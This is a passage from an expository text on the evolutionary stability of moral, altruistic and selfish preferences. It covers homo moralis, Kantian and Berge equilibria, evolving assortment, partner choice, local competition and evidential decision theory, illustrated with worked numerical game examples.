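The gap is easier to see in the extreme case where only the larger contribution counts. Each player's payoff is then 4 times the larger contribution minus the square of their own, and σ is again 1/2. Resident homo moralis with κ = 1/2 spread their contributions evenly between 1 and 2 and earn about 4.33. A mutant that contributes 0.5 or 2.5 with equal probability earns 4.75 among them. Resident altruists with α = 1/2 spread their contributions between 0 and 3 and earn 5, while a mutant that always contributes the same amount earns at most 4.5 among them.

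### Two ways to imagine everyone doing the same

Whether homo moralis can be repaired more thoroughly depends on what "if my partner did the same" means when a player tosses a coin. It could mean that the partner copies the action the coin produces, or that the partner tosses their own coin. In Rubinstein's game, every choice is worth 0 to a Kantian under the first reading, because both players always take the same action. Under the second, a fair coin is worth 3/4.

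Rare mutants who randomise do so independently of one another, so the second reading matches what they earn. No rare mutant can earn more than a homo moralis that follows this reading with κ = σ. Alger and Weibull already use this reading in their analysis of games with two actions, because they treat the probabilities themselves as strategies.

But Akdeniz and colleagues proved that with this change the contrast with altruism nearly disappears, because every equilibrium among these agents is also an equilibrium among altruists with α = σ. If a population has settled on a mixture of actions and one agent plays action x slightly more often, its own payoff changes by what x earns against the mixture. Its moral term adds, with weight σ, what it would gain if the partner also played x slightly more often. In a symmetric game, this equals what the partner gains from the agent's own x. The sum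 is the utility an altruist gets from x, so if homo moralis cannot gain from any such shift, the altruist cannot gain by switching to any action either.

Homo moralis therefore either behaves differently from altruists and is open to invasion, or behaves in a way that altruists could too. This undermines the idea that selection favours moral preferences over altruistic ones. But selection doesn't simply favour altruism either, because altruists can also settle into equilibria that homo moralis would avoid.

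Suppose each partner's payoff is 4 times the smaller of the two efforts, minus the square of their own effort. With σ = 1/2, a population of homo moralis can settle on any effort from 1 to 2, and a population of altruists on any effort from 0 to 3. Altruists who all put in 0.5 earn 1.75, and none of them wants to do more, because extra effort by one partner does not raise the benefit. A rare mutant that puts in 1 earns 2 on average, since half the time it meets another mutant. Altruists who all put in 3 earn 3 each, and a mutant that puts in 2 earns 4. Homo moralis never settles on 0.5 or 3. Altruism is therefore stable only where its equilibrium is one that homo moralis could also reach.

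### Roles, and mutants that look harmless

A similar choice arises when partners can take different roles. Suppose a coin toss decides which partner will contribute more in the earlier game where only the larger contribution counts, with σ = 1/2. Homo moralis contributes 2 in the high role and 1 in the low role, for an average payoff of 5.5. The contribution of 1 is wasted because the partner's 2 already determines the benefit. Homo moralis makes this contribution anyway because its moral term counts what a contribution of 1 would achieve if both partners made it. Altruists contribute 3 and 0 and earn 7.5 on average. As rare mutants among homo moralis, they earn 6.5, compared with the residents' 5.5, so they can invade. Homo moralis as a rare mutant among altruists also earns 6.5, but the residents earn 7.5, so it cannot invade.

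But the result changes if homo moralis judges whole plans, as Alger and Weibull proposed for Rubinstein's game. Its best plan is then to contribute 3 in the high role and nothing in the low role, as altruists do. Akdeniz and colleagues found that, as with randomising, once homo moralis is safe from invasion, its equilibria are also equilibria among altruists.

Akdeniz and colleagues also objected that the theorem sets aside mutants that behave like the residents when vanishingly rare, though such mutants may behave differently once they have a small share of the population. In the game where the smaller effort counts, they constructed a mutant whose effort matches the residents' effort of 1 as its share of the population approaches zero. When it makes up 10% of the population, there is an equilibrium in which residents put in 1.05 and mutants 1.1, and the mutants earn 0.0025 more. The advantage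 shrinks with the mutants' share but never reaches zero, and the theorem doesn't rule such mutants out.

Alger and Weibull do not appear to have answered the argument about altruists directly. Their 2023 correction, which also extends their 2013 theorem, concerns the half of that theorem about instability. That half covers preferences that lead to different behaviour from homo moralis, so it does not apply to altruists who behave the same way.

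### Can selfish and moral agents live together?

So far every resident has had the same preference, but real people differ. In one-shot public goods experiments, they typically contribute between 40% and 60% of what they could. In *Exploring the diversity of social preferences*, a preliminary 2018 paper, Ayoubi and Thurm asked whether a population with two resident types could be stable. For stability, they required the two types to earn the same payoff and any rare third type that behaves differently to earn less.

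Suppose a prisoner's dilemma gives each player 4 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 4.5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Suppose also that σ is 0.2 whatever the mix of types, and that half the population is homo kantiensis, who cooperate, and half is homo oeconomicus, who defect. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability 0.6 and earns 2.4 on average. A defector meets a cooperator with probability 0.4 and also earns 2.4 on average. A mutant that sometimes cooperates and sometimes defects earns less, so Ayoubi and Thurm call the population evolutionarily stable.

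If a lone defector gets 6 instead of 4.5, selfish and Kantian agents can still both earn 2.67, when σ = 1/3 and each type makes up half the population. But a mutant that cooperates half the time earns 2.75, so the mixture is no longer stable. Ayoubi and Thurm proved that for σ above zero, a mixture can be stable only if the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection add up to more than the two payoffs when only one partner defects. The index σ must also lie in a certain range, between 1/7 and 1/4 in the first example, where a lone defector gets 4.5. The game with payoffs 7, 5, 3 and 2 fails the first requirement, because 5 + 3 is less than 7 + 2.

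However, their definition has a serious weakness because it tests the mixture against third types without requiring the two resident types to return to their original shares after a disturbance. In the first example, they don't. If the cooperators' share rises from 50% to 60%, cooperators earn 2.72 and defectors 2.68, so the share keeps rising. If it falls to 40%, cooperators earn 2.08 and defectors 2.12, so it keeps falling. Small random changes would therefore eventually push the population towards one type. In the second example, the shares would return to equality, but the partial cooperators can invade. The mixture is therefore a poor explanation of lasting differences between people, at least when assortment is constant and the game is a prisoner's dilemma like these.

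### When agents know what their partners want

Rare mutants also face very different conditions if other agents can see their preferences. Suppose two partners choose efforts x and y, and the partner choosing x earns x + y + xy/2 − x², so each partner's effort makes the other's more productive. Matching is random, so σ = 0. Selfish residents each put in 0.67 and earn 1.11.

Suppose a rare altruist with α = 0.2 appears among them. If its preference is hidden, it puts in 0.8, its partner still puts in 0.67, and it earns 1.09, less than the residents. If its partner can see that it is an altruist, the partner expects it to work harder and raises its own effort to 0.70. The altruist then puts in 0.81 and earns 1.14, more than the residents. Visible altruism can therefore do better here without any assortment, because it changes what the partner does.

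If one partner's effort instead makes the other's less productive, the xy/2 term is subtracted and selfish residents earn 0.56. A visible altruist with α = 0.2 earns 0.54, because its partner cuts back. A visibly spiteful agent with α = −0.2 earns the most, 0.57, because it puts in less effort and its partner makes up part of the difference.

Alger and Weibull had studied known preferences in a 2012 paper. As Akdeniz and colleagues summarise it, the stable degree of altruism depends on assortment and on whether the partners' efforts reinforce or replace each other. In the 2013 theorem, by contrast, the game's payoffs don't affect the stable degree of morality. The 2012 paper compared only different degrees of altruism, selfishness and spite, so it doesn't show whether homo moralis would beat altruists when preferences are known.

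Commitment explains much of the effect, and it works outside families too. Alger and Weibull mention a manager who competes with a rival firm over how much to produce. If the rival knows that the manager's contract rewards sales as well as profits, the manager's firm earns higher profits than if the contract rewarded profits alone.

Visibility can also protect cooperation in the donation game, where defecting gives the higher payoff whatever the partner does. Suppose a few mutants enter a population of randomly matched defectors and cooperate only with agents they recognise as their own type. Against defectors the mutants defect and earn 0, as the residents do, but they earn 1 when they meet each other. Defection is therefore not evolutionarily stable, even though σ = 0. The mutants' advantage lasts only until another mutant can pass as a conditional cooperator and defect against them.

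When preferences are private, none of this is possible and selfishness prevails under random matching, as Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya found in 2007.

People know each other's preferences to some extent, and Akdeniz and colleagues think they are closer to full knowledge than to none. Humans are better than any other animal at working out what others want, so hidden preferences seem a strange explanation for why morality evolved in humans in particular. The genetic differences between human groups are about as large as those between groups of other primates, so genetic assortment doesn't set humans apart either. Human groups differ more in culture than in genes, which could be a source of assortment that other species lack.

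The theorem assumes that preferences are private, which is least realistic among relatives and regular companions, who know each other's preferences best. Assortment is high in these relationships, so the theorem also predicts the highest degree of morality there. The assumption is more realistic for brief dealings between strangers, where the predicted degree of morality is close to zero.

Another doubt concerns models in which agents can only maximise a utility function. According to *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, two modifications to the original indirect evolutionary models undermine their finding that preferences concerned with other people's payoffs can be stable. The strategies involved differ from utility maximisation in how hard they are to learn and carry out. Which behaviour survives may therefore depend on these complexity costs,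 which the theorem leaves out.

### Kantian equilibrium and Berge equilibrium

The economist John Roemer also uses Kant's name, but for agents who have ordinary preferences and an unusual way of reasoning. In Roemer's Kantian equilibrium, an agent who considers a change assumes that everyone else will change in the same proportion (Savva, Lombardi and Jain, 2026, *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism*). Homo moralis has an unusual preference but reasons in the ordinary way, taking the partner's behaviour as given.

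For example, suppose one fisher works six hours a day on a lake and another works three. They are in a Kantian equilibrium if neither would prefer that both change their hours by the same percentage, such as 10% more or 10% less. This rule lets people contribute different amounts, whereas homo moralis imagines both doing the same.

In simple symmetric games the two ideas lead to the same behaviour. In the public-goods game with a square-root benefit and a squared cost, homo kantiensis contributes 0.5. If two of Roemer's agents each contribute 0.5, neither wants to scale both contributions up or down. However, they are also in equilibrium if both contribute zero, because any multiple of zero is zero.

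Reasoning in Roemer's way does not by itself change the payoffs that selection acts on, so an agent that reasons this way can survive among selfish ones only with some protection, such as assortative matching or recognisable types. In the donation game it cooperates, so if types are hidden it can invade only when σ exceeds 1/2, like any other cooperator. If it can recognise others who reason as it does, and behaves selfishly towards everyone else, it can spread even under random matching, like the conditional cooperators.

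In a Berge equilibrium, named after the mathematician Claude Berge, each player's opponents together do whatever is best for that player, given what the player does. In a prisoner's dilemma this leads to mutual cooperation, because cooperating is always best for the other player. Players ignore their own payoffs, unlike Roemer's agents, who consider only their own.

Savva and colleagues connect Berge equilibrium to evolution by combining two earlier results. Burak Ünveren and coauthors found that in symmetric games, efficient Berge equilibria are generally also Kantian equilibria. Alger and Weibull proved that evolution favours partly Kantian preferences under assortative matching. Savva and colleagues conclude that in symmetric social dilemmas, sufficiently assortative matching selects the cooperation that Berge equilibrium prescribes, even if nobody consciously follows the Golden Rule.

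Full cooperation can require strong assortment. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 7, 5, 3 and 2, it requires an index of assortativity σ of at least 2/3, which is higher than the index for siblings. Even then, selection supports the cooperative behaviour rather than the motive behind it. Outside social dilemmas, altruism and Kantian reasoning can prescribe different actions. In Rubinstein's game, a visitor who cared only about the host's payoff would play B, as the altruist does, while the Kantian would toss a coin.

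Savva and colleagues study a planner who wants rules that always lead to the right outcome, without knowing in advance what people want. Their main result is that if people play Berge equilibria and could have any strict ranking of the outcomes, the only efficient choice rules the planner can put into practice are dictatorial ones, which always select one fixed person's favourite outcome. With three or more self-interested people, the planner has other options, such as letting one person choose who will make the decision. Savva and colleagues prove that this rule fails among strategic altruists, because in Berge equilibrium other people cannot push the outcome below what a person already has, and these protections conflict across the situations the planner has to provide for. Roemer found a more favourable result for his own concept, Kantian equilibrium. In economic settings, a planner can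 use it to achieve the proportional solution, which is efficient and non-dictatorial.

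## Theory: when matching and competition can themselves change

Every result so far assumes that the matching process stays fixed while preferences evolve, and that an agent's success depends on how its payoff compares with those of the whole population. But people choose their partners, and some are choosier than others, so matching can change too. Selection may then push assortment up to its maximum or down to zero. Partners can also be rivals, as when two farmers who swap help bid for the same field, and selection can then favour spite.

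### Inheriting the tendency to assort

In Alger and Weibull's theorem, a mutant has different preferences from the residents but finds partners in the same way. Newton (2017), in *The preferences of Homo Moralis are unstable under evolving assortativity*, dropped this restriction. Newton pointed out that how strongly individuals match with their own kind probably has genetic and cultural causes too, so selection can act on it. Homo moralis with κ = σ is then no longer stable. Selection instead removes behaviour that is Pareto inefficient, meaning that some other outcome would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. It also removes behaviour that is not a Nash equilibrium, meaning that an agent could gain by switching on its own.

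In the donation game, both universal defection and universal cooperation can be invaded. If everybody defects and earns 0, a few mutants who cooperate and match only with each other earn 1 each and spread. If everybody cooperates, a few defectors who accept any partner earn almost 2, as they do under random matching.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 7, 5, 3 and 2, two kinds of mutant can invade the partial cooperation that was stable among siblings. Residents who cooperate two thirds of the time earn 4.56. Mutants who cooperate and deal only with each other earn 5, and mutants who defect and meet only residents earn 5.67. A prisoner's dilemma has no stable behaviour in Newton's setting, because its only equilibrium, mutual defection, is inefficient.

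Evolving assortment helps more when people need to settle on a convention. Suppose two partners earn 2 each if both use convention A, 1 each if both use B, and nothing if they differ. A population that uses B is in equilibrium, and a few users of A cannot invade it if σ is fixed below 1/2. If the A users can match only with each other, they earn 2 and take over. Users of B cannot invade a population that uses A, whether σ is fixed or they match only with each other.

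In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators' survival depends largely on whether defectors can meet them. Once residents earn the highest payoff that two partners can share equally, newcomers can do better only by meeting residents. Wang and Wu (2026), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, summarise Newton's paper as showing that Kantian preferences can prevail when combined with parochialism. In Newton's model, parochial agents meet only one another, so cooperators would last as long as no defector could get around this matching rule.

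### Voting on how much to sort

A society can also settle on one level of assortativity for everybody. In *Assortativity Evolving from Social Dilemmas*, Nax and Rigos (2016) studied agents who either cooperate or defect and who vote on whether matching should become more or less assortative. The level of assortativity, σ, is a cooperator's chance of meeting a cooperator minus a defector's chance of meeting one, and it does not depend on the share of cooperators.

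Agents vote according to the payoff they have just received. Those whose partner acted the same way tend to vote for more assortment if they did well and for less if they did badly. In mixed pairs, these tendencies are reversed. The assortment index then moves in the direction that gets more votes, while the share of cooperators rises or falls with their payoffs.

In the donation game, Nax and Rigos's equations reduce to two rules. Cooperation spreads when σ is above 1/2, as before, and σ rises when more than half the population cooperates. The second rule follows from how players vote. Votes from mixed pairs cancel, because the exploited cooperator wants more assortment and the defector wants less. Pairs of cooperators vote for more as strongly as pairs of defectors vote for less, so σ rises when pairs of cooperators outnumber pairs of defectors, which happens exactly when cooperators are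 the majority.

If 60% cooperate and assortment σ is 0.6, both rise until everybody cooperates and assortment is complete. If 40% cooperate and σ is 0.4, both fall to zero. If 60% cooperate but σ is only 0.4, the result depends on whether voters raise σ above one half before defectors become the majority.

Nax and Rigos found that in all the social dilemmas they considered, only full assortment or none can be stable. Which of the two is harder to upset depends on the game. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift that either can shovel. Each would rather have the other do it, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. Suppose a driver gets 1 if only the other shovels and 0 if neither does.

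If two drivers who shovel together get less than 1/2 each, they tend to vote against assortment, because they might have done better with someone else. The drivers who want more assortment are those who shovelled alone, and there are fewer of them as assortment rises, so assortment settles at zero. If shovelling together is worth more than 1/2 each, satisfied pairs vote for more assortment, which leads more people to shovel. Once enough people shovel, each increase in assortment leads to another.

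Random matching is also the more robust outcome in what Nax and Rigos, following the economist Thomas Schelling, call the missing hero dilemma. In this game, a player never gains by cooperating, but the pair's total payoff is highest when exactly one of them cooperates. In prisoner's dilemmas, high assortment and high cooperation emerge in most cases, although the exact payoffs matter.

If matching by preference evolved the same way, κ would end up at 0 or 1, and partly moral agents would exist only temporarily. But this all-or-nothing pattern comes from the assumption that sorting costs nothing. Nax and Rigos suggest that if sorting were costly, an intermediate level of it could last, as a compromise between its cost and the cooperation it supports. Their voters are also rather crude, since they react to their latest payoff without working out how a change in σ would affect them.

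### Picking a partner from a sample

Assortment by choice works differently from assortment by family. In *Positive and negative selective assortment*, Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Hauert (2025) studied what they called positive selective assortment. Each player meets k random others, sees their strategies, and chooses a partner who uses the same strategy as the player. If there is none, the player takes a partner at random.

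Suppose a share x of the population cooperates. A cooperator fails to find another cooperator only if all k candidates defect, which happens with probability (1 − x)ᵏ. A defector ends up with a cooperator only if all k candidates cooperate, which happens with probability xᵏ. In the donation game, the average payoffs are

- cooperators: 1 − 2(1 − x)ᵏ
- defectors: 2xᵏ

Cooperators therefore do better when xᵏ + (1 − x)ᵏ is less than 1/2:

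| Number of candidates (k) | Cooperation spreads when the share of cooperators is |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | never |
| 3 | between 21% and 79% |
| 10 | between 7% and 93% |

With three candidates, a population that starts with more than 21% cooperators settles at 79% cooperators, and one that starts with fewer ends up with none. Izquierdo and colleagues show that a mostly cooperative stable state exists in any prisoner's dilemma once the sample of candidates is large enough. Full cooperation is never stable at any sample size, because a lone defector has only cooperators to choose from and earns 2 while the cooperators earn 1.

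The index of assortativity at a given mix is 1 − xᵏ − (1 − x)ᵏ. With ten candidates it is nearly 1 when half the population cooperates, but only about 0.1 when 99% do, and it goes to zero as defectors become rare. The theorem defines σ for rare mutants, so it would give σ = 0 here and predict selfishness. Yet a population with 93% cooperators can be stable. The theorem does not cover such mixed populations, but the example shows that σ for rare mutants can be a poor guide to them.

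A constant index of assortativity gives even a very rare mutant some partners of its own kind. This assumption is reasonable for interactions between siblings, but not for a stranger searching for a partner in a crowd.

The model's weak point is that defectors pick each other, although they would do better with cooperators. If both types picked cooperators whenever they could, both would find them equally often, and defectors would again earn 1 more than cooperators. The model also counts only the encounters that a player starts, so a cooperator loses nothing when a defector picks it. Choosing partners protects cooperators only if they can turn defectors away.

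### Partners who must both agree

In Wang and Wu's model, agents know each other's preferences, pair up by mutual consent, and agree on how to play. They may toss a coin to assign roles. An outcome is stable if every agent is willing to keep its agreement and no two agents would both rather leave their partners and pair up with each other. Material payoffs in the stable outcomes determine which preferences spread.

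Play is efficient if it maximizes the sum of the two partners' payoffs. Selfish agents may fail to play efficiently. In a prisoner's dilemma with 4 for mutual cooperation, 3 for mutual defection, 5 for a lone defector and 1 for a lone cooperator, they all defect and earn 3. Agents who care only about the total can end up with the smaller share of it. In one of Wang and Wu's examples, the highest total is 10, with 8 for one partner and 2 for the other. These agents accept either role, so a greedier type can take the 8 and leave them the 2.

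Two kinds of preference avoid both problems:

- A **morally constrained selfish** agent values its own payoff if the pair plays efficiently, and gets zero utility otherwise.
- A **parochial efficient** agent values the pair's total payoff if its partner has the same type, and gets zero utility from any other partner.

Wang and Wu set all material payoffs above zero, so a parochial agent prefers anything it might do with its own kind to anything it might do with outsiders. In symbols, its utility is

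u(x, y) = π(x, y) + π(y, x) if the partner is of the same type, and 0 otherwise.

Wang and Wu call both kinds evolutionarily dominant, meaning that they earn at least as much as any rival type in every game, in every stable outcome and at every population share. Parochial efficient agents pair up with each other and produce the largest possible total. If that total is 10, they average 5 even when one partner gets 8 and the other gets 2. No rival type can average more than 5, because no pair can produce more than 10.

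A parochial agent differs from homo moralis because it asks what two of its kind can achieve together, which may require the two to take different roles. In Rubinstein's game, two parochial efficient agents flip one coin to decide who plays A and earn 1.5 each on average, while two Kantians do as well only if somebody has assigned them roles beforehand.

Wang and Wu also checked altruistic preferences, which add a fixed fraction of the partner's payoff to one's own. For every such fraction, they could construct a game in which some other type does better, even with partner choice.

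### What hidden preferences do to partner choice

Private preferences make it harder for agents to find their own type. In Wang and Wu's second model, agents see only each other's labels, and everyone knows what proportion of each type carries each label. Two agents leave their partners for each other only if the move would benefit both even when some agents with the right label turn out to be another type and behave badly.

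This requirement defeats the morally constrained selfish agents. Suppose efficient play gives one partner 4 and the other 2, and these agents are stuck in the worse role with partners of another type. Two of them could pair up and toss a coin for the roles, which would give each 3 on average. But a new partner might be of the other type, which always insists on the better role. The agent would then get 2 if the coin gave it the worse role and 0 if the coin gave it the better one, because both would insist on the better role and play inefficiently. Its expected payoff with such a partner is 1, so if fewer than half of those with the right label are of its own type, it does better to stay with its current partner.

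Parochial agents in the same position get no utility from their current partners, so they leave for any chance of meeting their own kind. Wang and Wu prove that when parochial efficient agents are present, partners in every stable outcome carry the same label, and agents who share a label with any parochial efficient agent play efficiently with each other. As a result, the parochial efficient type stays dominant when preferences are hidden.

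In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 4, 3 and 1, no selfish agent can share a label with parochial ones in a stable outcome, because everyone with that label has to cooperate and a selfish agent would defect to earn 5. The parochial agents therefore earn 4 and the selfish ones earn 3. The two types sort completely, although nobody fixed σ in advance.

The result requires labels that agents cannot choose or fake, and everyone must know what the labels reveal. If a selfish agent could copy the parochial agents' label, it would earn 5 among them. Wang and Wu's definition treats such an outcome as unstable, but it doesn't explain how a population would arrive at accurate labels. They suggest that labels become finer as parochial agents leave bad partners and other people see who left and how they behaved afterwards. This may be realistic in a village, where reputations last, but it is less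 so among strangers who can change their names.

A dominant type also only has to do at least as well as its rivals. A newcomer that cooperates and is just as good at finding its own kind does equally well, so selection doesn't remove it. Dominance is weaker than evolutionary stability in this way, but stronger in that it holds at every population share.

Partner choice can also make cooperation stable by pairing agents of different types. Wang and Wu describe a population split equally between two types of agents, who care about their partner's payoff only if the partner is of the other type. All pairs are mixed, and everybody cooperates and earns 4. If one type grows to 52% of the population, its surplus members have to pair with each other, and they defect and earn 3. The type's average falls to 3.92, so its share shrinks back.

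People can end up sorted by group without wanting to be with their own group. In Bilancini, Boncinelli and Tampieri (2021), *Strategy Assortativity and the Evolution of Parochialism*, people from different social groups play a prisoner's dilemma in pairs. They can cooperate with everyone, with nobody, only with their own group or only with others. People who behave alike tend to meet, for instance because their preferences take them to the same places. The model assumes only this matching by behaviour, but matching by group emerges in equilibrium. So if people mostly deal with their own group, it doesn't follow that they care about the group itself.

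### When partners are also rivals

So far, assortment has helped cooperators because their payoffs were compared with those of the whole population. The scale of competition is the set of agents with whom an agent's payoff is compared when types are selected, and it can be much smaller than the population.

Suppose people live in large groups and play the donation game with randomly chosen groupmates. If a share p of a group cooperates, its cooperators earn 2p − 1 and its defectors earn 2p. The defectors lead by 1 in every group, whatever p is. Now let half the groups have 90% cooperators and half have 10%:

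| | Groups with 90% cooperators | Groups with 10% cooperators | Average over the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperators earn** | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.64 |
| **Defectors earn** | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.36 |

Most cooperators live in the cooperative groups, so 82% of their partners are cooperators, compared with 18% of defectors' partners. The index at this mix is 0.64, which is above the threshold of 1/2. If payoffs are compared across the whole population, cooperators earn 0.28 more than defectors on average, so they spread.

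If each agent's payoff is compared only with its groupmates' payoffs, cooperators become less common in both kinds of group. Making the groups differ more doesn't help, since defectors' lead of 1 doesn't depend on p. Cooperators still mostly meet cooperators, but so do the defectors they compete with, because both draw partners from the same pool. Assortment therefore gives cooperators no advantage. The same would be true of AI agents if training graded each one only against the others in its group.

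Small groups make this worse for cooperators, because a cooperator never receives its own help. Defectors lead by 1.5 in a group of five where everyone meets everyone else, and by 3 in a pair.

Competition can also be partly local. Suppose that selection subtracts a fraction s of the group's average payoff from each member's own. In large groups, cooperators then spread through the population only if

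σ > 1 / (2 − s).

The threshold is 1/2 when competition is spread over the whole population (s = 0), 2/3 when s = 1/2, and 1 when competition is entirely local (s = 1). In the example above, where σ = 0.64, cooperators spread as long as s is below about 0.44.

### Groups, migration and war

Matching and competition are connected because people often interact with and compete against the same people. *Evolution of preferences in structured populations* (Alger, Weibull and Lehmann, 2020) includes this connection in a model of preference evolution. Human ancestors most likely lived in groups of about 5 to 150 adults for more than a million years, with some migration between groups. Biologists model such a population as many islands with equal numbers of inhabitants, where some of the young move to other islands.

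If an individual on one island has a new preference and most of its descendants stay there, they are likely to meet each other even though the preference is rare in the world as a whole. Staying therefore produces assortment, and Alger and colleagues derive its level from group size, survival, migration and conflict instead of assuming a value. But the descendants also affect each other's chances of surviving and reproducing. Siblings may fight over food, or join forces against an enemy. Alger and colleagues stress that one cannot in general separate these effects from assortment.

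They count a preference as stable if no new preference, starting from a single carrier, can persist in the long run. As before, agents don't know each other's preferences and play an equilibrium. An individual's fitness is the expected number of individuals in the next period who got their trait from that individual, so the model covers both genetic inheritance and people copying their elders or successful neighbours.

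The result looks like the 2013 theorem when measured in fitness. Stable preferences combine self-interest with a Kantian concern for what one's own fitness would be if others in the group behaved the same way. The Kantian part vanishes if all the young migrate or if groups are very large.

The stable preference looks different in terms of material payoffs, such as food or income. When these payoffs have only a small effect on fitness, it generally has three parts: self-interest, a Kantian concern and a concern for the payoffs of one's groupmates. The last can be positive (altruism) or negative (spite). Alger and Weibull's earlier models did not include it because a partner's success had no direct effect on an agent's own in those models.

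A simplified version for pairs shows where the three parts come from. Suppose an agent's fitness is its own payoff minus λ times its partner's payoff. If λ is positive, the partner is a rival, and if λ is negative, the partner's success helps the agent. The number λ corresponds to what Alger and colleagues call the coefficient of fitness interdependence. The preference that ranks strategies by a rare mutant's fitness is then

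u(x, y) = (1 − σ) × π(x, y) + σ(1 − λ) × π(x, x) − (1 − σ)λ × π(y, x)

The first two terms are the selfish and Kantian terms of homo moralis with new weights. The Kantian weight grows with σ, but rivalry reduces it, because a mutant who does well alongside another mutant is also helping a competitor. The third term is the partner's actual payoff, which lowers the agent's utility when λ is positive and raises it when λ is negative. If λ is zero, the formula reduces to homo moralis with κ = σ.

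For example, if σ is 1/2 and λ is 1/4, an agent puts a weight of 1/2 on its own payoff, 3/8 on the Kantian payoff and −1/8 on its partner's payoff, which makes it partly moral and slightly spiteful.

In games where agents choose amounts, the three weights can be reduced to one number. The agents settle where a homo moralis would settle if its degree of morality were

κ = (σ − λ) / (1 − σλ).

This is a version of what biologists call scaled relatedness, which corrects for competition between relatives. Under more specific conditions, Alger and colleagues find a stable preference that combines only one's own payoff and the payoff one would get if all the others did the same. Scaled relatedness determines the weight on the second part.

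In the public good game with a square-root benefit and a squared cost, siblings who are not rivals have σ = 1/2 and κ = 1/2, and each contributes 0.41. If λ is also 1/2, rivalry cancels the effect of assortment, so κ is zero and each contributes 0.32, as two selfish strangers would. Two strangers with σ = 0 and λ = 1/2 have κ = −1/2 and each contributes only 0.20, which leaves them worse off than if they had been selfish. Alger and colleagues call preferences anti-social when they lead to lower payoffs than selfishness does, and pro-social when they lead to higher ones.

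In the donation game, rivalry raises the assortment needed for cooperation:

| λ | Agents cooperate when σ is above |
|---|---|
| −1/2 | 0 |
| −1/4 | 0.29 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1/4 | 0.67 |
| 1/2 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1 (never) |

In the last row, only the difference between the two partners' payoffs matters. The agent then wants to do better than its partner, but helping lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2.

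War between groups has the opposite effect. If a group is more likely to defeat its neighbours when its members are well fed, a groupmate's success helps everybody in the group. Alger and colleagues show that as the risk of conflict rises, the third part of the stable preference starts as spite or envy, disappears at one intermediate level, and then becomes altruism. This altruism extends only to the agent's own group.

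Cultural transmission can have the opposite effect. If people copy the habits of successful neighbours, neighbours compete with each other to be copied. One person's good harvest then makes their neighbours less likely to be copied. Alger and colleagues find that this local competition can produce anti-social preferences.

These results explain more than the 2013 theorem does, but they are harder to test because the model can account for selfish, spiteful, moral or altruistic people, depending on migration and conflict. A test would need to measure conflict, local competition and σ separately. Low migration both raises σ and keeps relatives competing with each other. Selection may therefore favour selfish behaviour in a village whose young people never leave, even if assortment there is very high, and may favour generosity at a lower σ in a village that has to defend itself against its neighbours.

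## Theory: whether the stable preference is evidential reasoning

The models so far show which preferences a stable agent acts as if it had, but not why it acts that way. Homo moralis cares about following a rule that would work well if its partner followed it too. A purely selfish agent could make the same choices if it treated its own choice as evidence about its partner's.

### The same formula from a selfish agent

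Take an agent that wants only its own material payoff and follows evidential decision theory. It thinks that with probability r its partner will do whatever it does, and that otherwise the partner will play some strategy y. If the agent plays x, it therefore expects

r × π(x, x) + (1 − r) × π(x, y).

This is the utility function of homo moralis with κ = r. The two agents rank their options the same way for every y, so they have the same equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 7, 5, 3 and 2, for example, homo moralis with κ = 1/2 cooperates with probability 2/3 if it expects its partner to do so. A selfish evidential reasoner does the same if it thinks its partner will copy it with probability 1/2 and otherwise cooperate with probability 2/3.

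The match requires r to be the same for every option. If an agent thought others were likelier to share its generous impulses than its mean ones, r would differ between them, and no single κ would reproduce its choices. If agents randomise, the match also requires the partner to use the same probabilities but draw its action independently.

Alger and Weibull treat the Kantian term as part of the agent's preferences, and their agents have correct beliefs. On the evidential reading, the term is a belief, possibly false, that the partner will copy the agent with probability σ.

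### Natural selection as an evidential calculation

Skyrms saw the resemblance between selection and evidential reasoning long before homo moralis was proposed. In *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994), he argued that Jeffrey's decision theory is the correct framework for evolutionary games in which like meets like. If partners meet at random, every strategy has the same chances of meeting each kind. In the 2002 paper, Skyrms compared that case to Leonard Savage's decision theory, in which the probabilities do not depend on the act.

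An example with clones shows that the choice of calculation matters. Two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 2 each, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 7 and the cooperator 1. A common shortcut in biology adds the partner's payoff, multiplied by relatedness, to one's own. Clones have a relatedness of 1, so the shortcut gives 6 to each of two cooperators, 4 to each of two defectors, and 8 to each member of a mixed pair. It is then always best to do the opposite of one's partner, and a biologist using the shortcut would predict a population that contains both types. But clones only meet their own type, so cooperators earn 3, defectors earn 2, and cooperation spreads. Jeffrey's calculation and the utility function of homo kantiensis both give 3 and 2 directly.

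Skyrms also derived Hamilton's rule this way. If the cost and benefit of helping are fixed, cooperation spreads when R times the benefit exceeds the cost, where

R = Pr(partner cooperates | agent cooperates) − Pr(partner cooperates | agent defects).

For the evidential reasoner above, this difference is r, because its partner cooperates with probability r + (1 − r)y if the reasoner cooperates and (1 − r)y if the reasoner defects.

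The agents in Skyrms's models do not reason, however. They are hard-wired, so an agent's type is its act, and conditioning on one is the same as conditioning on the other. When types are preferences, conditioning on type can differ from conditioning on act.

### What a rational agent would have to want

In 1998 the philosopher Elliott Sober described the "heuristic of personification", which says that selection favours a trait if and only if a rational individual trying to maximise its fitness would choose that trait. Cooperation can evolve in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma under assortative matching, which seems to be a counterexample if a rational agent would defect. Sober recognised that the counterexample assumes a rational agent never chooses a dominated act, an assumption that evidential decision theorists reject.

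In *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour*, Okasha and Martens (2016) tested the heuristic by giving two rational players a utility function and checking whether their equilibria matched the outcomes of selection. In games like the donation game, the match is exact if each player values its own payoff plus r times its partner's, where r is the difference in probabilities that Skyrms called R.

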